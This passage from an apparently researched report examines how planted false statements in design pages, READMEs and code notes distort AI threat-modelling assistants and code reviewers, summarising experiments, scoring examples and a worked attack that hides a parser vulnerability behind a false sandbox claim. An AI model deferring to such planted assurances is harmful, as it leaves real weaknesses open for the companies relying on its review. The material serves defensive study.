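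More importantly, the falsifications were still instructions. The planted text labeled a piece of information as wrong and instructed the model to change it, as in the false correction described earlier. Watson and colleagues think this worked so well because users often make such requests and following them doesn't require the model to abandon its task. The trials therefore show that models readily accept false corrections, but they don't measure how often models accept a false statement with no request attached. That rate could be lower, because the model would have no instruction about which of two conflicting values to use, or higher if the attacker overwrites the true value and leaves no conflict or instruction to detect. Experiments on AI code reviewers test false claims more directly.

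### When a document contradicts what the model knows

Research on "knowledge conflicts" does measure the effect of plain false statements, though with general-knowledge questions. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), an early benchmark, asked six models 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, news and Olympic records. Each model answered first from memory and then with a document in which the researchers had altered the answer. When its own answer was right and the document's was wrong, Claude Opus adopted the document's answer 31% of the time, Claude Sonnet 40%, Gemini 1.5 Flash 49%, Llama 3 53%, GPT-4o 61% and GPT-3.5 63%. The paper's summary puts the rate at over 60%, which is true only of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5.

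Models were more likely to accept an error if it was small. In one example, the maximum daily dose of a drug was 30 mg, and GPT-4o's answer from memory was 20 mg. It repeated a document's false figure of 45 mg but went back to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. Models also accepted errors more often when they had assigned a low probability to their own answer. Both patterns help an attacker who poisons a design page. A false claim that a file parser runs in a sandbox is not surprising, because sandboxing is an ordinary precaution, and the model has no answer from memory about this company that would conflict with it.

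Those models are now more than two years old, and later work with newer ones gives mixed results where the model knows the answer. *IRB* (2026) found that models with the right information mostly kept to it when retrieval went wrong. But failed retrieval may just return passages about something else, which are easier to ignore than a passage that states a wrong answer. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026), GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 dropped correct answers in about 57% and 56% of cases when the context was wholly false. Both expressed more confidence in wrong answers as the share of misleading text grew. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) tested Qwen3.5-35B on questions it could answer correctly without help. Given a wrong context, it answered only 8.2% of them correctly, though it didn't necessarily adopt the false answer in all the other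 cases. Llama 3.1 8B mostly declined to answer in the same test.

Asking Qwen to write down what it knew before answering raised its score from 8.2% to 67.0%, but Pham and Tran found that the gains vanished where the model lacked the knowledge. Their mathematics helps explain why. Let q be the probability that an answer is right, given all the evidence the model has. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1 and declining to answer scores 0, the expected score from answering is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. The model should therefore answer only if q is above 1/2.

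When the document and the model's memory disagree, the odds that the document is the one that is right come from two terms:

log odds = log(ρ_c / ρ_m) + log(P(E | document right) / P(E | memory right))

Here ρ_c and ρ_m are the probabilities, among such conflicts, that the document and the model's memory are right. The second term measures how well the evidence separates the two possibilities. The size of the disagreement doesn't help separate them, because an error in either the document or the memory can produce the same amount of disagreement.

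A model usually has no memorized information about a private system, so nothing in its memory conflicts with the document, and q depends mainly on how often similar documents are right. If 95% of the statements in the company's documents are true, and nothing marks this one as unusual, a perfect reasoner given the same evidence would also accept the false statement about the sandbox.

A cautious assistant could require a higher probability before crediting a protection. If wrongly crediting one does c times as much harm as rightly crediting one does good, the threshold rises from 1/2 to c/(1 + c). With c = 9 the threshold is 90%, which the sandbox still meets. With c = 99 it is 99%, and the assistant credits almost none of the protections it reads about, whether or not they exist.

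### When the model has nothing to compare it with

The closest measurement of this situation uses events that happened after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, wrote a short news-style passage asserting a false answer to each of 3,629 questions about world events. The passages contained no instructions. In the ordinary prompt, they warned the model that the passage might be wrong and told it to give whichever answer it believed. About half the questions concerned events before the models' cutoffs. The rest concerned later events, and without a passage the models answered at most 10% of those correctly.

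| Model | Adopted the false answer, events before cutoff | Adopted the false answer, events after cutoff | After cutoff, with a prompt to check the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 92.0% | 91.2% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 80.5% | 94.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.1% | 94.1% | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 93.4% | 89.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 88.8% | 76.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Not tested | 71.6% | 60.9% |

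GPT-5.1 resisted more than half of the false passages about earlier events and almost none of those about later ones. A private system is like the later events, however new the model is. The comparison is limited because each question came with one passage and no information about its source, and the passages about later events may also have differed in topic and difficulty.

Asking a model to check the passage gave limited protection. The checking prompt also told the model to rely on the passage if it seemed sufficient and coherent, as a well-written false passage does. On a subset of 902 later questions, o4-mini adopted 82.3% of the false answers with the ordinary prompt, 97.3% when told to put the passage first, and 95.6% when told to check it as well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became harder to mislead, but almost entirely because it declined to answer more often. It also declined more often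 when the passage was true, and its accuracy on true passages fell from 71.6% to 56.0%.

On questions about earlier events, an explicit warning that the passage might be deliberately misleading restored 546 of the 552 correct answers that GPT-5.1 had lost under the checking prompt. On the 902 questions about later events, the same warning only lowered o4-mini's adoption rate to 75.2%. The warning tells a model to rely on its own knowledge, which doesn't help with events that its knowledge doesn't cover.

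A false document can mislead a model even when the store also contains true ones. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, tested this with 15,476 articles about invented people, companies and events, so that no model could answer from memory. Six OpenAI models searched the collection and could read any number of articles within 100 rounds of tool use. In half the runs, the researchers placed one plausible false article at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy was 65.1% without the false article and 18.2% with it, although several true articles contradicted it. The models seldom searched further when sources disagreed, and they stayed confident in their wrong answers.

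This looks worse than Korn's result, in which agentic RAG mostly resisted a plain false passage. The experiments are not directly comparable, because Korn used general-knowledge questions and Shah and Ozgur's false article always held the top position. Still, being able to search for corroboration protects an assistant only if it does the search, and the invented facts are closer to what a company's own documents contain.

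### Injection scores for current models

AI developers publish their safety tests in system cards, which accompany a model's release. These now routinely cover prompt injection, and the scores are high. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports two figures from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for robustness against direct injection, where the user supplies the malicious instruction, and 97.13% against indirect injection. If those scores are the share of attempts resisted, nearly 3 in 100 indirect attacks still worked. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. According to the commentary on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, robustness against indirect injection improved again.

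These results are encouraging about hidden instructions, and they fit the case in which two OpenAI models ignored the command that Check Point Research found in a malicious program. They don't show that the same models would reject a false claim about a sandbox. In Watson and colleagues' experiment, the Claude model refused every override but accepted 45% of the falsifications, even though those were partly instructions, which it could have recognised.

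OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on jailbreaks (attempts by users to get round a model's safety rules), prompt injection and hallucinations, but no heading for false statements in supplied documents. A relevant test could appear under a broader heading. The newest system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic are the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and the card for Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. None of the injection results reported here includes the rate at which a model repeats a plain falsehood from a document. A security team would need that rate to judge how its assistant would handle the support agent's sentence.

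## How a threat model goes wrong without looking wrong

If the assistant accepts the support agent's sentence about a sandbox, its draft may still look correct, with a complete diagram, threats in every STRIDE category and a source for each claim. The harm comes when the company works through the draft's priorities and leaves the parsing worker exposed.

### Six forms of distortion

A poisoned document can distort a draft in at least six ways, shown here on the invoice service.

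| Form of distortion | What the document might convey | Effect on the draft |
|---|---|---|
| A component left out | A supplier now reads the invoices, and the company has retired the parsing worker | Threats 1, 2 and 3 disappear |
| A trust boundary moved | The file store and the worker sit in one trusted zone | The worker's input looks safe, so threats 1 to 3 seem far-fetched |
| A protection credited that does not exist | The worker runs in a sandbox | Threat 1 stays on the list with a low score |
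| A likelihood lowered | Only a few long-standing customers can upload files | Threat 1 keeps its impact but looks improbable |
| An area declared out of scope | Another team owns the worker and has already modelled it | The draft names the worker and analyses none of its threats |
| Real threats buried | The web front end has dozens of small weaknesses | Threat 1 competes for attention with many entries like threat 12 |

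Leaving out a component removes the most analysis with the least change to the text. Without the parsing worker, the assistant does not analyze six of the 33 combinations that the element-by-element method covers. The nine remaining threats are all correct, so a reader who checks each one finds no error.

An attacker can hide a trust boundary without stating anything false. GitLab's *Threat Modeling HowTo*, a guide for the software company's own staff, says that threats typically appear at trust boundaries. It compares two diagrams of the same feature, one showing five components and their connections and the other showing two boxes joined by an arrow. The simple diagram is not wrong, according to the guide, but few detailed threats can be deduced from it. At the invoice company, a diagram that merged the file store and the parsing worker into one box labelled "invoice processing" would also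 be accurate, but it would hide the boundary that makes threat 1 visible.

Some distortions exploit good practice. Under OpenAI's published threat-modelling instructions for coding agents, which Tessl's *security-threat-model* reproduces, the agent must exclude out-of-scope items explicitly, separate the running system from tests and build tools, and note what attackers cannot do so that it does not inflate severity. A README that falsely described the worker as a test tool would exploit the first two steps, and a false statement about who can upload files would exploit the third. The agent also must not list a protection without evidence. This rule should stop it from inventing a sandbox, but it may accept a false sentence in the README as evidence.

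Burying works best when a tool limits the number of threats, as AegisShield does with its default of three per STRIDE category. The sound analysis of the invoice service has two elevation-of-privilege threats, numbers 1 and 10, so a document that suggested two more striking ones could push threat 1 off the list. In a tool without a limit, the extra entries would only make the draft longer. GitLab warns against such padding too, because many obscure threats distract people from the likely and damaging ones.

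### How the worst threat drops to tenth place

Suppose the support agent's edit to the design page says that the parsing worker is isolated and has no network access. The company's assistant scores each threat by multiplying likelihood by impact, both rated from 1 to 5. Scores of 20 or more are critical, 12 to 16 high, 6 to 10 medium, and 5 or less low. The scores here are invented.

| Threat | Score and rank with the true page | Score and rank with the poisoned page |
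|---|---|---|
| 1. A malicious PDF takes over the worker | 4 × 5 = 20, first | 1 × 5 = 5, tenth |
| 2. A complex PDF ties up the worker | 3 × 3 = 9, joint seventh | 3 × 3 = 9, joint sixth |
| 3. A PDF makes the worker reveal internal addresses | 3 × 2 = 6, joint tenth | 1 × 2 = 2, twelfth |
| 12. Error pages reveal software versions | 4 × 1 = 4, twelfth | 4 × 1 = 4, eleventh |

The assistant lowers the likelihood of threats 1 and 3 because a hijacked worker with no network access could not send stolen invoices anywhere. A careful analyst might object that isolation should lower the impact score instead, since it limits the damage but does not stop a malicious PDF from arriving or exploiting the library. That correction would give 4 × 2 = 8, which is still only medium. Because the formula multiplies the two numbers, a false protection can reduce the result by lowering either one. OpenAI's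 instructions set priority by likelihood and impact "adjusted for existing controls", so an assistant following them could also count the same protection twice.

The finished draft still has twelve threats and covers every STRIDE category. The entry for Threat 1 names the existing protection and accurately cites the design page. A tool that compared the quotation with the page, as STRIDE GPT does with code, would find a match. Threat 2 is still rated medium, which suggests that the assistant examined the worker properly. The draft also drops its advice to put the worker in a sandbox, since the worker appears to have one.

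Scoring schemes that reward form would not catch the problem. *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025) graded models' threat-modelling reports on a five-point scale. To earn full marks for identifying threats, a report needed at least five distinct threats, each with an identifier, name, description, STRIDE category, entry point, asset and mitigation. The poisoned draft could meet that standard even if threat 1 were missing.

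### Measuring distortion when drafts vary

A threat can also drop out of a draft by chance. Language models usually pick each token at random from several likely candidates, so the same documents can produce different drafts. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight small models on assigning STRIDE categories to six threats against 5G phone networks, with ten runs per threat. The smaller models' answers often changed between runs.

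To distinguish the effect of poisoning from chance, the invoice company could run its assistant ten times with the true design page and ten times with the poisoned one. It would then count the drafts in which threat 1 is rated high or critical. Counting every mention would miss the effect, because the threat stays on the list in the example. Suppose threat 1 gets one of those ratings in 9 of the 10 clean runs and 2 of the 10 poisoned runs.

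Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least this lopsided if the edit had no effect. Eleven of the 20 drafts rate the threat highly. If the edit made no difference, those eleven could fall anywhere among the 20 runs, and there are C(20, 11) = 167,960 equally likely ways to place them. The number of ways that put k of them in the clean group is:

C(10, k) × C(10, 11 − k)

For k = 9 this is 10 × 45 = 450, and for k = 10 it is 1 × 10 = 10. A two-sided test also counts the mirror images, k = 2 and k = 1, which add 460. This gives p = 920 / 167,960, or about 0.005, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The size of the effect is less certain. The observed fall is 70 percentage points, but with so few runs a standard 95% interval extends from about 27 to 87.

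One clean run and one poisoned run would not be enough to show that the poisoning had an effect. If only the clean draft listed the threat, the same test would give p = 1, because the only other arrangement, with the threat only in the poisoned draft, is equally extreme. Even with unaltered documents, two drafts from an assistant that lists threat 1 in 90% of runs will disagree about it 18% of the time. Three runs on each side are still too few. If the threat appeared in every clean draft and no poisoned one, p would be 0.1. With four runs on each side and the same pattern, p would be 0.03.

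The company should also choose the threat before it looks at the results. If it tested all twelve threats and reported the one with the largest change, a common correction would lower the usual 0.05 threshold to 0.05 / 12, or about 0.004, and the result in the example would no longer pass. The clean page should contain a harmless sentence where the poisoned page has the false one, in case any added text changes the drafts. Two drafts can describe the same threat in different words, so the person who matches threats across drafts should not know which drafts came from the poisoned page.

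Combining results across runs can hide part of an effect. Pourhanifeh and colleagues generally counted a category as chosen if it appeared in at least five of the ten runs. That rule makes sense for measuring accuracy, but a threat that fell from ten appearances to five would still count as chosen.

### How accurate assistants are without an attack

Applications with known weaknesses provide the most useful baseline. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) tested ThreMoLIA, an assistant they had built on GPT-5. They gave it diagrams and descriptions of two practice applications with catalogued security holes, and renamed both applications to make the model less likely to recognise them. They ran each configuration three times and combined the results.

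ThreMoLIA covered all seven known holes in the first application. In the second, a mock banking application with 63 known holes, it covered 46 from a data-flow diagram alone, 54 with some project documentation and 52 with more. Merging the last two sets of results raised the total to 58. Microsoft's older threat-modelling tool, which applies fixed rules, covered four of the seven and 35 of the 63. Adamov and colleagues did not count false alarms, so these figures don't measure how much irrelevant material ThreMoLIA produces.

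Scores for assigning STRIDE categories are much lower. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2025), in *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security*, gave five general-purpose models the same six 5G threats that the later study used. Each model had to decide whether each of the six categories applied to each threat, making 36 yes-or-no decisions. Average accuracy rose from 63% to 71% with worked examples and internet search, and the best model averaged 72%. Those figures overstate the models' ability, because only 14 of the reference answers are yes, so a program that always answered no would score 61%.

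In the later study, the best of 52 configurations found 11 of the 14 correct categories and added seven wrong ones. None of the models' answers expressed uncertainty. But these were small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, and some of their errors are debatable. All five models in the 2025 study classed the impersonation of a network component as spoofing, which was marked wrong because the reference answers were based only on the effect on the phone's user. A wrong category also does less harm than a missing threat, since a team can still fix a mislabeled problem.

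Assistants have also fallen short of human threat modellers. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools with the work of novices and experts on two biometric login systems. The tools did worst on the threats experts had found. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* (Zelenskiy and Sadovykh, 2025) tested models on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models suggested some plausible threats missing from the reference list, but lacked the depth and reliability of expert threat models. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Automated Threat Modeling* (Batista, 2025) tried STRIDE GPT with three models and four prompt styles on one application. No combination matched the human threat model in all six categories.

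The choice of model makes a large difference. In *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models*, GPT-5-mini met every criterion for a threat-modelling report, while GPT-4o-mini often failed. GitLab tells staff to use at least Claude Opus 5 with its threat-modelling assistant, because smaller models produce noticeably weaker coverage. The newest models in these experiments date from 2025, so the best assistants of late 2026 probably miss fewer threats.

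### Whether ordinary errors matter more

A security manager could reasonably conclude that poisoning is a distraction. With no attacker involved, even the merged ThreMoLIA results missed five of the 63 security holes in the imitation bank. Ordinary mistakes affect every company that uses these tools, but nobody has documented a poisoned threat model in real use.

Some arithmetic supports the manager. In the invented test, threat 1 fails to appear as high or critical in 10% of clean runs and 80% of poisoned ones. At those rates, if a share *a* of the company's drafts relies on a poisoned page, the overall chance of missing the threat is 0.1 + 0.7*a*. Poisoning adds as much as ordinary error only when *a* reaches 1/7, or about 14%, and nothing suggests that poisoning is nearly that common.

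This calculation counts every miss as equally harmful, but an attacker chooses which threat disappears. When the assistant misses a threat by accident, the threat may be trivial, and the company suffers only if someone happens to find the weakness. When an attacker has hidden threat 1, the attacker already knows about the weakness and wants it to stay open. If that makes exploitation 50 times as likely, the break-even share falls from 1/7 to 1/350, or about 0.3%. Nobody has measured how common poisoning is or how much more often attackers exploit the weaknesses they hide, so the comparison can't be settled yet.

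Repeated runs also correct accidental omissions better than deliberate ones. With the same invented rates, if the runs are independent, at least one of three clean drafts would rate threat 1 highly 99.9% of the time. With the poisoned page, that falls to 49%, because all three drafts rely on the same false sentence.

Poisoned training data can cause this kind of selective failure. In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) trained two small models on poisoned data to investigate security alerts. The models consistently dismissed genuine alerts about one chosen user, although the extra training seemed to have improved them. An average accuracy score could easily miss a failure that narrow. But an attacker who can only edit a wiki page can't retrain the model, so the experiment doesn't show that a context document could have the same effect.

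Ordinary errors are also partly predictable. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy found that models tend to miss second-order threats, which follow from an earlier attack. For example, someone who eavesdrops on a 5G link can replay the captured traffic to impersonate a user or alter data. Almost every model labelled the eavesdropping only as information disclosure. An attacker who knew that models miss such threats could exploit the omission without poisoning anything.

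### Altered wording in a network-security tool

*RAG-targeted Adversarial Attack on LLM-based Threat Detection and Mitigation Framework* (Ikbarieh, Aryal and Gupta, 2025) reports one of the closest experiments to poisoning a threat-modelling assistant. It tests a tool that explains attacks on networks of connected devices, using ChatGPT-5 Thinking as the language model. A conventional classifier first examines network traffic and names the type of attack. The tool then retrieves a description of that attack and the specifications of the device that will defend against it. The model uses this material and the traffic data to explain the attack and recommend defences.

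The researchers altered the attack descriptions in the tool's knowledge base. They trained a small stand-in model to recognise each attack from its description, then replaced words with near-synonyms until the stand-in gave the wrong answer. They expected wording that confused the stand-in to weaken ChatGPT's analysis too. The altered descriptions replaced the originals, so the tool was certain to retrieve them. The new text contained no commands and was meant to keep the original meaning.

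The test covered 28 attack classes from two public collections of network traffic. The researchers and eight judge models scored each answer out of 10, with three points for the analysis, three for the recommended defences, two for technical depth and two for clarity.

| Traffic collection | Scored by | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-IIoTset | Judge models | 9.85 | 9.23 | 0.62 |
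| Edge-IIoTset | Researchers | 9.73 | 8.69 | 1.04 |
| CICIoT2023 | Judge models | 9.69 | 8.62 | 1.07 |
| CICIoT2023 | Researchers | 9.67 | 8.43 | 1.24 |

In one case, changing five words in the description of port scanning, in which an attacker probes a device for open services, lowered the researchers' score for ChatGPT's answer from 10 to 8. ChatGPT still noticed the suspicious traffic and recommended sensible defences such as firewall rules. But it no longer clearly linked the evidence to port scanning, and it left out a program designed to detect such scans. The answer was well organised and had no invented facts, so a reader who had not seen the original answer would have had little reason to suspect it.

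Ikbarieh and colleagues call the damage "measurable, albeit limited", and parts of the study's design may have exaggerated it. The researchers scored the answers themselves. The judge models always saw the pre-attack answer first, which could have favoured it. The paper reports no repeated runs, so the change in any single answer could be chance. Averaging over many attack classes reduces the effect of chance but can't remove a bias that affects every comparison in the same direction.

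Other choices in the experiment may have understated how effective a poisoned design page would be. The prompt still named the correct attack, so the model could use its general knowledge to recover from a confusing description. The altered text also made no false claim about any protection. The experiment shows that small changes to background documents can make a security analysis less specific, but it doesn't show whether an attacker could use them to remove a chosen threat.

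### How an error reaches later work

A false statement in a threat model can affect later security work. Codex Security, for example, uses its stored threat model when it rescans code and ranks findings. OpenAI calls the editable version a "project overview" and suggests listing entry points, trust boundaries, sensitive data and the areas the team wants reviewed first. It also advises users to edit this overview before anything else if the findings seem wrong or incomplete. The overview therefore strongly influences where the scanner looks, which is useful both to the team and to an attacker who can add a false sentence to it.

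At the invoice company, the overview might describe the parsing worker as isolated, either because Codex Security took the claim from the README or because an engineer pasted it in from the design page. According to OpenAI, the model first ranks likely issues during a scan, and the tool then tries to reproduce them in a clean container. Trying to reproduce the issues removes false alarms, but the tool can't test an issue the model never raised. If the tool did test the flaw in the PDF library, it could confirm that a malicious file takes over the program. The test still couldn't show whether the company's real worker has a sandbox, because the container is not the company's deployment.

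OpenAI's *Codex Security* explains that users can inspect the overview, so a knowledgeable engineer might catch the error. Under OpenAI's *threat-model*, the instructions for a separate threat-modelling stage, Codex reuses a stored threat model only if the repository and its version both match, so a generated error should not automatically carry over after the code changes. But if the false sentence is still in the README, the next draft may repeat it. Codex also keeps a threat model supplied by the user until the user asks for a revision, and a sufficiently detailed AGENTS.md or SECURITY.md file can replace the threat model. The instructions tell Codex to treat repository contents as data with no authority to change its workflow. That rule is aimed at hidden instructions and does not exclude a false statement about a sandbox.

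OpenAI's documentation shows a path that an error could follow, but no one has published an experiment that plants a false statement in a Codex Security threat model and measures what later scans miss.

Threat models can also determine how a project handles outside reports of security flaws. Apache Magpie (2026), an open-source project that helps software maintainers use AI agents, has a threat model that maintainers use to assess these reports. They check each report against the security properties the project claims and the risks it disclaims, and can close some reports on that basis. If the invoice company worked this way, a researcher who reported the malicious-PDF flaw might be told that the worker's isolation already deals with it.

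Magpie labels each claim by its origin, and a claim inferred from the code can never justify closing a report. A claim counts as "documented" if it appears in a file written by the project's maintainers, so a false sentence that got into such a file could qualify. The project also tested its rules on about 40 past reports and other items, and narrowed three claims as a result. After those changes, the rules would not have closed any item that the project later fixed. A test like this can expose a false claim about a component only if an earlier report concerned the same weakness.

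## What experiments on AI security reviewers show

An AI code reviewer judges whether code is safe by reading the code and any text that other people or programs have written about it. A threat-modelling assistant makes a similar judgement about a system's design. In both cases, an attacker can place a false claim of safety next to the material under review, and the outcome depends on how much weight the model gives that claim. Code review is the closest case to threat modelling that researchers have tested, partly because they can easily show a model the same flawed function twice, changing only the claim, and compare the verdicts.

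If a comment claims that a program checks its input, an AI code reviewer can look for the check in the code. This gives it a large advantage over the invoice company's assistant, which has no similar way to find out whether the parsing worker runs in a sandbox.

### True and false notes about the same code

The experiment in *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) best isolates the effect of a false claim. Liu and Gao used PrimeVul, a public collection that pairs C and C++ functions containing known security flaws with the developers' fixed versions. They built a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it, to write notes about each risky operation in a function. A note could be an assurance that a check protects the operation or an alarm that a check is missing. Each model read a function with its notes, then judged the function vulnerable or safe.

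In the flawed functions, Liu and Gao replaced the true alarms about the flaw with false assurances. One described line 12 as a check on an index, but line 12 was only a return statement. In the fixed functions, they added false alarms that a check was missing. A careful reader could disprove nearly all of these notes from the function itself. Liu and Gao then compared the model's verdicts with those it gave when it was given true notes about the same operations.

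The study covers 916 pairs of functions, eleven model configurations and 16,572 audits, but much of that went into testing defences. The main comparison used 187 pairs, and only 83 flawed functions and 97 fixed ones were suitable for false notes, so the result for any single model depends on a small sample.

With true notes, DeepSeek's deepseek-chat found the flaw in 62 of the 83 flawed functions. With false assurances, it found 53, missing ten it had caught with true notes and catching one it had missed. False alarms made it more accurate on fixed functions, the opposite of their intended effect. It correctly cleared 45 of the 67 fixed functions with true notes and 53 with false alarms, because an alarm about a missing check often made it look for the check and find it.

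| Model | Change in flaws found when false assurances replaced true notes |
|---|---|
| glm-5.2 | −19 points |
| kimi-k3 | −19 points |
| qwen3.7-flash | −14 points |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | −14 points, on only 29 functions |
| qwen3.7-max | −13 points |
| deepseek-chat | −11 points |
| qwen-plus | −1 point |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | +4 points |

The drops for deepseek-v4-pro and the small changes in the last two rows could be due to chance. The other three configurations showed no significant drop. False alarms did not significantly lower the accuracy of any of the eleven configurations.

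### Measuring the asymmetry

Accuracy can hide how much a model defers to its notes. A model that calls nearly every function vulnerable has little room to move when it reads a false alarm, so it will look resistant. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

Δ(assurance) = P(safe, given false assurances) − P(safe, given true notes), on flawed functions

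Δ(alarm) = P(vulnerable, given false alarms) − P(vulnerable, given true notes), on fixed functions

A = Δ(assurance) − Δ(alarm)

Suppose a model reads 100 flawed functions and calls 25 of them safe when given true notes and 36 safe when given false assurances. The assurance shift is +0.11. It also reads 100 fixed functions and calls 30 of them vulnerable when given true notes and 25 vulnerable when given false alarms, so the alarm shift is −0.05. The asymmetry A is 0.11 − (−0.05) = +0.16. A model that followed both kinds of false note equally would have an asymmetry of zero, even if it followed them often.

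Liu and Gao devised this measure after seeing results from four configurations, so they could easily have mistaken noise for a pattern. To guard against that, they wrote down their hypothesis and planned analysis before running seven more models. The mean asymmetry for those seven was +0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.24. The asymmetry was positive for every model except kimi-k2.6, which labeled most functions vulnerable regardless of what was in the notes.

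The models' written answers suggest why this happens. After a false alarm, a model typically looked at the cited operation, found the check and rejected the note. After a false assurance, it more often repeated the note as fact and turned to other parts of the function. By a conservative count, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms and 28% of false assurances. One of the eleven configurations, qwen-plus, disputed assurances slightly more often than alarms, and false assurances hardly affected it on these functions.

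Perhaps assurances are harder to disprove, because a model has to establish that no check exists, whereas it can reject an alarm by finding a single check. Liu and Gao tested this by asking deepseek-chat to verify each claim separately. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could usually identify a false assurance when asked to check it. Assurances were still somewhat harder to refute, since among 57 pairs of flawed and fixed functions, it refuted every false assurance for 36 of the flawed functions and every false alarm for 48 of the fixed ones.

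The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. When Liu and Gao pooled several sets of functions, deepseek-chat and qwen-plus each fell about 8 points because of false assurances, well below the largest falls in the table. All the models came from four Chinese developers, and most ran with reasoning turned off.

Two features of the design may also have inflated the falls in detection. First, each false assurance replaced a true alarm, so the model lost a correct warning as well as gaining a false claim. For deepseek-chat, true notes raised detection by about 6 points over no notes, which suggests that the lost warning could account for a good part of the 11-point fall. The support agent at the invoice company would add a claim about a sandbox to a page that had no warning to remove. Second, the prompt described the analysis as exact for the function's own code, which gave the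 models a reason to trust it. That description applied to alarms as well as assurances, so it does not readily explain why the models treated them differently.

### When the prompt claims the code is safe

A blunter claim about a whole file, rather than one operation, can have a much larger effect. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 247 files with known flaws and 250 files in which developers had fixed the flaw. Of the five versions of the request, one was neutral, two suggested or asserted that the file had a flaw, and two suggested or asserted that it did not, for a total of 14,910 queries. The table compares the neutral request with the strong claim of safety.

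| Model | Flawed files flagged, neutral | Flawed files flagged, claim of safety | Fixed files flagged, neutral | Fixed files flagged, claim of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
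| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

Newer models resisted better. The drop for Opus 4.5 could have been due to chance after correction for the number of comparisons, and the weaker suggestion of safety lowered each Claude 4.5 model's result by only about 2 points.

The first two columns need to be read alongside the last two. Under the neutral request, Sonnet 4.5 flagged almost every file, including 97.4% of the flawed ones and 95.7% of the fixed ones. Some of the latter flags were correct, because the fixed files had other flaws. Alexopoulos and colleagues checked 240 flags on fixed files by hand and judged a quarter of them to be genuine.

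They also checked whether each flag on a flawed file identified the actual flaw. For Sonnet 4.5, 42.4% of flags did so under the neutral request and 58.5% under the claim of safety. Multiplying these percentages by the detection rates shows that Sonnet 4.5 found the actual flaw in about 41% of flawed files without the claim and 44% with it. For Opus 4.5, the figures were 52% and 55%. The claim of safety therefore seems to have removed mainly flags about something else. This may be because the strong claim named the type of flaw it denied, which could have helped the model find it.

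That is reassuring about these two models, though a flag with the wrong explanation can still lead an engineer to the right file. The results for the older models are not reassuring. When told the code was safe, GPT-4o-mini identified the actual flaw in 8 of the 247 files.

In a more realistic test of two widely used review tools, the researchers refined the text accompanying changes that reintroduced known flaws, and the tools then approved 32 of the 33 changes. Text based on fixed templates gave no reliable advantage and sometimes aroused suspicion.

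### Flagging less and judging worse

A model can miss more flaws because it has become less willing to flag anything or worse at telling safe code from unsafe code. The difference would show in how a hypothetical reviewer judged 100 flawed functions and 100 fixed ones.

| Situation | Flawed functions flagged | Fixed functions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No claim of safety | 80 | 60 |
| Less willing to flag anything | 60 | 40 |
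| Worse at telling the two apart | 60 | 60 |

The reviewer misses 20 more flaws in both of the lower rows. In the middle row it also raises 20 fewer false alarms, so prompting it to be more suspicious might restore the original balance. In the bottom row its flags have become less informative, which more suspicion would not fix.

In threat modelling, a general drop in the AI's willingness to report threats would shorten the whole list or lower all the scores. A team that knew what a normal draft looked like might notice. An attacker who wants to hide threat 1 would rather change only how that threat is treated.

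In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) found that context changed how willing models were to report vulnerabilities. They tested eight models on identical code while varying the code's supposed author, the prompt's description of the task, and the supposed result of an earlier security check. For each kind of context, they took the difference in detection rate between a reassuring version and an alarming one, then divided it by the model's normal detection rate. The average effect was 33.2% for the task description, 23.5% for the earlier check and 18.4% for the author.

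Shahriar and colleagues then plotted the change in flawed functions flagged against the change in fixed functions flagged, for 48 combinations of model and context. The slope was 0.994 and the correlation 0.965, so a context that made a model flag 10 percentage points more of the flawed functions typically made it flag about 10 points more of the fixed ones too. Precision, the share of flags that were on flawed functions, stayed near 50%. The researchers compare the effect to a volume knob. GPT-5.2 began to flag one set of nine flaws only after the prompt credited the code to a senior security engineer, and it correctly explained two of them.

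This evidence that context leaves a model's judgement intact is weaker than it looks. Half of the functions in the test were flawed, so flagging functions at random would also give a precision of 50%. The models could barely distinguish the flawed functions from the fixed ones to begin with, so their judgement had little room to get worse. A model that was good at the task might respond differently.

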